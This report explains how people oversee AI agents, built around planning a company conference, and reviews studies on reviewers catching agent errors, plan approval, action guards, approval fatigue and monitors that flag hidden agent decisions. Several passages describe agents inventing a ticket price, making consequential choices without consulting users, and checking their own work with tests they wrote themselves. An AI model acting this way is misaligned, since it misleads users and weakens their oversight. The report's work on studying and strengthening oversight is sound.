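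*Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) treats the choice of when to review as a problem of minimising the loss from work that doesn't match what the user wants plus the effort of each review. For the conference, the user might check the plan before the agent signs the venue's contract, the invitations before they go out, and the menu before the caterer's deadline, and let the agent work alone in between.

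People would still have to make some decisions even if the agent never made a mistake. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coding agents that also mentions planning a wedding, argues that as agents take on more complex work, more decisions come up that are personal, specific to an organisation or dependent on information that only one person has. People would then spend their effort specifying and evaluating the work instead of doing it. The paper makes this argument in response to the objection that rapid progress will soon remove the need for people.

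This preserves the evidence claim for facts such as the legal dispute, but not for coach times or room names, which a reliable agent could check itself. The acceptance claim still holds for the welcome speech, because the brand manager might dislike it even if the agent is very good at predicting what they will like. The authority claim doesn't depend on the agent's error rate. Even if an agent calculated the final bill to the cent, someone at the company would still have to decide whether to pay the extra $420.

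## How well users find faults, and what helps them

The calculation of whether reviewing the conference is worth the cost assumed that the user would find a serious fault half the time. Experiments on two other kinds of work suggest this is roughly right. People checking an agent's answers to questions about the web caught 54% of the wrong ones, and people checking programs written by an agent fixed 39% of the hidden defects. At 39%, the two-hour review would be worth $234 instead of $300, which is still more than its $100 cost.

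### Checking answers from the web

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. In the first study, each person had Magentic-UI work on three tasks at once. The pizza cart was wrong in only one of nine completed attempts. But when participants asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, ten of twelve answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment.

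In the second study, people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its statements to screenshots, and a *specification* listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. People caught 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, nearly nine minutes a task compared with six and a half for the other two. People saw each kind of summary on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

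For the third study, the researchers added the specification to Magentic-UI's usual trace and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in this table follow from the published averages:

| | Standard trace | New interface |
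|---|---:|---:|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 4 min 31 s | 3 min 50 s |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface helped people catch wrong answers faster, but not more often. Accuracy rose slightly, but only because people rejected two correct answers with the standard trace and none with the new interface. People who missed a fault were more confident that there wasn't one when they used the new interface. With 12 participants, these estimates are imprecise, and the study could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy.

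The researchers wrote the new interface's notes by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was wrong. A requirement got a green tick if the agent claimed to have met it, and the researchers suspect these ticks added to the false confidence. A column of "confirmed" entries in the conference report could have the same effect.

### Silent defects in programs

*Looks Fine to Me* began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. They said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had already done well several times. Some realised only afterwards that they had been checking less. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

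In the experiment that followed, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each worked with a coding agent on six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, it had a defect that made the checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

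People readily identified the visible failures, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nearly all of them had done some checking of their own:

| How far the attempt got | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---:|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
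| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that showed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted check. The largest drop was the 25 attempts in which participants checked something, but nothing specific to the task. In one task, the program had to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

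Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this also holds for events, someone who has organised conferences would be a better reviewer than someone who uses agents every day.

The rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen their earlier results. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because the second group had only six people, but it is still a reason to keep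 checking carefully after the agent gets a booking right.

### Why people miss faults

Users check work less carefully when it looks reasonable. In the study of the three summaries, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed sensible. The flowchart, which emphasised the process most, had the lowest detection rate. An agent that compares five caterers, lists their prices in a table and picks the best one will look careful even if it then orders lunch for the wrong date.

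People also tend to check what is easy to check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw participants confirm that the arithmetic was right, or that a screenshot matched the text, but miss an error elsewhere. Adding up the seven lines of the conference budget is this kind of check, because the total can be right whether or not lunch has been arranged for the speakers. Asking the agent "Is the coach sorted out?" instead of comparing the coach and flight times is about as weak a check as asking a coding agent to check its own code.

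Finally, people's criteria change as they look at the agent's work. Seven of the 12 participants in the first study changed what they wanted after seeing some of it, for example by adding dishes once they had seen a menu. One noticed that a list had only five of the six relevant recipes and decided that was good enough. Three noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day, and each wanted a different calculation: the average price, the highest price or the weekend price. For the conference, this is a reason to look at the schedule while it can still be changed.

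### From aquarium tickets to a conference

These percentages can't be applied directly to a conference, though the reasons people missed faults are more likely to apply. In the programming study alone, the share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Some participants said the tasks felt unimportant, and a user might check their own event more carefully. But the user also has more to check, can't test the conference by running it first, and may not be able to see evidence held by a supplier.

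Studies of travel planning come closer to the subject. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) had people try two AI planning tools to learn how they express and revise their wishes, and deliberately didn't evaluate the plans. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and people could get involved at either stage. This worked well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out where necessary. But plans that merely seemed plausible led people to misjudge how far they could trust the agent. None of these studies measures how many faults people find in the arrangements for an event.

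### Agreeing the plan first

Magentic-UI shows users its plan before it starts and lets them edit the plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, calls this co-planning and lists it as one of four kinds of oversight, along with instructions given beforehand, monitoring during the work and review afterwards. Co-planning is meant to identify the important requirements early, which should also make later checks easier.

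Reasonable evidence suggests that people use this stage to state what they want. Seven of the 12 participants in the first Magentic-UI study added preferences to the plan. Several wanted the agent to ask more questions, and two wanted it to ask them all at once. For the conference, the agent could ask in a single message whether the cap includes tax, whether the speakers will eat with the guests and whether anyone should sit apart.

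Agreeing the plan does much less to catch mistakes in carrying it out. "Find the ticket prices and compare them" was a sound plan for the aquarium, but the agent still made up a price. Similarly, a user can approve "book a coach from the airport" and the agent can still book one that leaves too early. The plan is more useful if it marks the points where the user will have a say later. Wang and colleagues call these control points and suggest putting them where there are real alternatives, trade-offs or commitments. The user would then have a say in the choice of venue but not in the order in which the agent emails the hotels.

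### Approval before deposits and other commitments

Magentic-UI also has *action guards*, which pause the agent before an action that is hard to undo and ask the user to approve it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends the same for high-impact actions and says agents should prefer drafts and trial runs where possible. For instance, an agent could write the invitations to 80 customers and leave them in the drafts folder. These design recommendations are sensible, but they don't show how many bad actions users would stop.

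In the interviews for *Magentic-UI*, participants said that action guards would make them more comfortable doing other work while the agent ran. These interviews appear to come from the same 12 sessions as the pizza study, so the two papers aren't independent evidence. Four participants wanted to be able to suggest an alternative when a guard interrupted them, instead of only accepting or rejecting the action. For example, a user asked to approve a $4,200 hotel booking may well want to reply "yes, but with free cancellation".

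An agent may already have made the important choice by the time it asks for approval. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites designed to manipulate their users. OpenAI's Operator asked before placing an order, but it frustrated participants by choosing among several valid options without consulting them. An agent planning an event should therefore tell the user which hotels it rejected, and why, when it asks them to approve one.

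Constant watching isn't a good substitute. In that study, supervision helped mainly because people stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected. It also made them less aware of the manipulation, because they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its quickly changing screen. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* summarises a comparison of oversight strategies that found a similar limit. The choice of strategy affected how often users were exposed to problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. An approval step can show the user the coach booking at the right moment, but the user still has to notice the departure time.

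The details shown at the approval step also matter. *EnvOS* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in ten pairs of runs in which a fact changed without notice before the agent committed to something. The agent succeeded in all ten runs where the final review page showed the current details again, and failed in all ten where it didn't. Although the experiment tested an agent, a person who approves an old summary is in much the same position. The conference agent should therefore look up the flight times again before asking the user to approve the coach.

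### The cost of asking too often

If the conference agent sends 200 emails and forms and the user spends 30 seconds approving each, the approvals will take 100 minutes, almost as long as the two-hour review. Most of the messages will be harmless questions about prices and availability, so the user will probably stop reading them. Anthropic's testers seem to have done the same when they approved most of the dangerous commands hidden among ordinary ones.

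In a survey of software professionals for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step, and 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading its reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. One interviewee described almost abandoning review under pressure to deliver. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

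The conference has about eight commitments that are hard or expensive to undo: the contracts with the venue, caterer, hotel, equipment supplier and coach company, the speakers' tickets, the print order and the invitations. Eight approval requests are few enough for the user to read properly. The agent can handle everything else within the limits in the brief.

### Lists of assumptions and links to evidence

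Half the participants in the study of the three summaries praised the list of assumptions, and two used it to find errors. Such a list is most useful when the user knows something the agent doesn't. Someone who lives in Washington state would object to "assumes the family are not residents", and the conference user would object to "assumes the speakers don't need lunch" if they had promised the speakers a meal. But the interface that combined assumptions with links didn't help people catch more wrong answers, so a list of assumptions can't replace specific checks.

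Links save time, which is probably why people found errors faster with them. But links can also make people trust an answer too easily. Some participants accepted wrong answers because every point had evidence, and some didn't open all the screenshots behind a claim. A link may also lead to a genuine page that answers a different question. *HANSEL* (2026) tested an interface for checking web agents, and one of the wrong answers it used came from a search in Highland Park instead of Detroit. Similarly, the user of the conference agent could open a real coach quote and overlook that it was for the wrong airport.

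Evidence that comes from the agent itself needs particular care. Wang and colleagues point out that when an AI writes both a program and its tests, the tests are not independent evidence, and the user has to check them too. Similarly, if the agent misread the date of a conference, its checklist will probably have the wrong date as well, so the venue's contract is a better source.

### Monitors that point out hidden choices

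An agent can list only the assumptions it recognises. A *monitor*, usually a separate model, reads the agent's work and points out choices that the user never saw. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, present AgentMonBench, which tests monitors on software projects. It has three sets of 100 tasks:

- *SpecGAP* deletes several conditions from a program's documentation. The monitor has to find what the program does that the documentation no longer mentions.
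- *SilentSwap* changes five of a program's behaviours so that they contradict its documentation but still pass its existing tests. The monitor has to find the changes.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses real coding sessions in which the user objected to an agent's decision. The monitor sees the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision that the user most needs to check.

FeedbackTrace is closest to the conference example. In one session, the agent's clean-up procedure risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. Similarly, an agent planning the conference might sort hotels by price and discard the only one within walking distance of the venue. The final booking would be real and within budget, but the user wouldn't know that the agent had ruled out a closer hotel.

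Eight models tried these tasks, first with the raw record and then with one that a program had reorganised. For a session, the program groups each user request with the actions the agent took and what it said afterwards, so related evidence from distant parts of the record appears together. Two AI judges scored from 0 to 1 how closely the monitor's answer matched the decision behind the user's objection. Seven of the eight models did better with the reorganised record, but the best score rose only from 0.513 to 0.518. The improvement was clearer on SilentSwap, where all eight models got better at locating the changed code.

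A useful monitor also has to stay quiet when there is nothing to report. Sun and colleagues tested this with 50 FeedbackTrace sessions that contained a decision worth showing to the user and 50 similar sessions that didn't. In each cell, the first figure is the share of the former that the monitor flagged, and the second is its share of false alarms among the latter:

| Monitor | Raw record (%) | Reorganised record (%) |
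|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90 / 88 | 94 / 84 |
| Kimi K3 | 50 / 40 | 58 / 30 |
| GLM-5.3 | 46 / 36 | 54 / 16 |

Luna flagged almost everything, so its 94% is less impressive than it looks. Suppose that the conference agent makes 40 choices, four of which the user would want to see, and that the rates for whole sessions also apply to single choices. With the reorganised record, GLM-5.3 would flag about two of the four, along with six that don't matter. Luna would probably flag all four, but also about 30 others. The user could read GLM-5.3's eight flags in a few minutes and might find a choice they would never have thought to ask about, but the flags would leave out about half of what they need to see.

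Sun and colleagues also added this kind of review to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, the plan was to pick the best-performing setting, but it didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases found) mattered more. Codex chose accuracy without asking when it had no review, but asked which to use when the review was added. The review revealed the hidden problem in all five tasks, but the researchers had picked tasks that contained one and ran each task only once with the review and once without. Their tests of the monitors also didn't measure whether users would act on the warnings.

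### A review schedule for the conference

Before opening the agent's report, the user can write down what would do the most damage on the day. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that people record their own view before they see the agent's. For the conference, the list might include a guest with an allergy getting the wrong meal, 20 people stranded at the airport, and two customers in a legal dispute sitting side by side. The user can then make a specific check for each, which they might not have thought to do from reading the agent's well-organised table.

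The two hours could then be divided like this:

| When | What to check | Who else could do it | User's time |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Before signing with the venue | Date, both rooms and their capacity; total cost with tax and service charges; cancellation terms; who serves the food | A planner for the contract, a program for the total, a director if the price is above the user's limit | 60 min |
| Before printing | Room names, times and speakers against the current bookings; wording and colours; QR codes | A program for names and times, the brand manager for wording and a colour proof, a colleague with a phone for the codes | 15 min |
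| A week before | Number of lunches, nine dietary requests, coach against current flight times, hotel guest list, seating | A planner or colleague to phone the caterer, a second agent to compare the emails | 35 min |
| On the day | Signs in place, sound at the back of the room, coach on its way, special meals with the right guests | Venue staff, the technician, a colleague at the door | 10 min |

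The times are only a suggestion. Half of the total time goes to the venue because its contract is the largest single cost and sets the date and rooms for everything else. The user still needs to approve the other contracts and the invitations as they come up, but can do so quickly if the agent shows the current terms and the alternatives it rejected.

The check planned for a week before the event should take place a day or two before the hotel's free cancellation period ends. That also leaves time before the caterer's final deadline. If the guest list changes after this check, someone has to repeat the checks that depend on the list.

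Someone other than the user can do most of these checks. The main exceptions are the seating, because of the legal dispute, and whether the schedule gives customers enough time with the managers. The user will be busy greeting people on the day, so a colleague should have the list of nine names and stay with the special meals until each guest has the right one.
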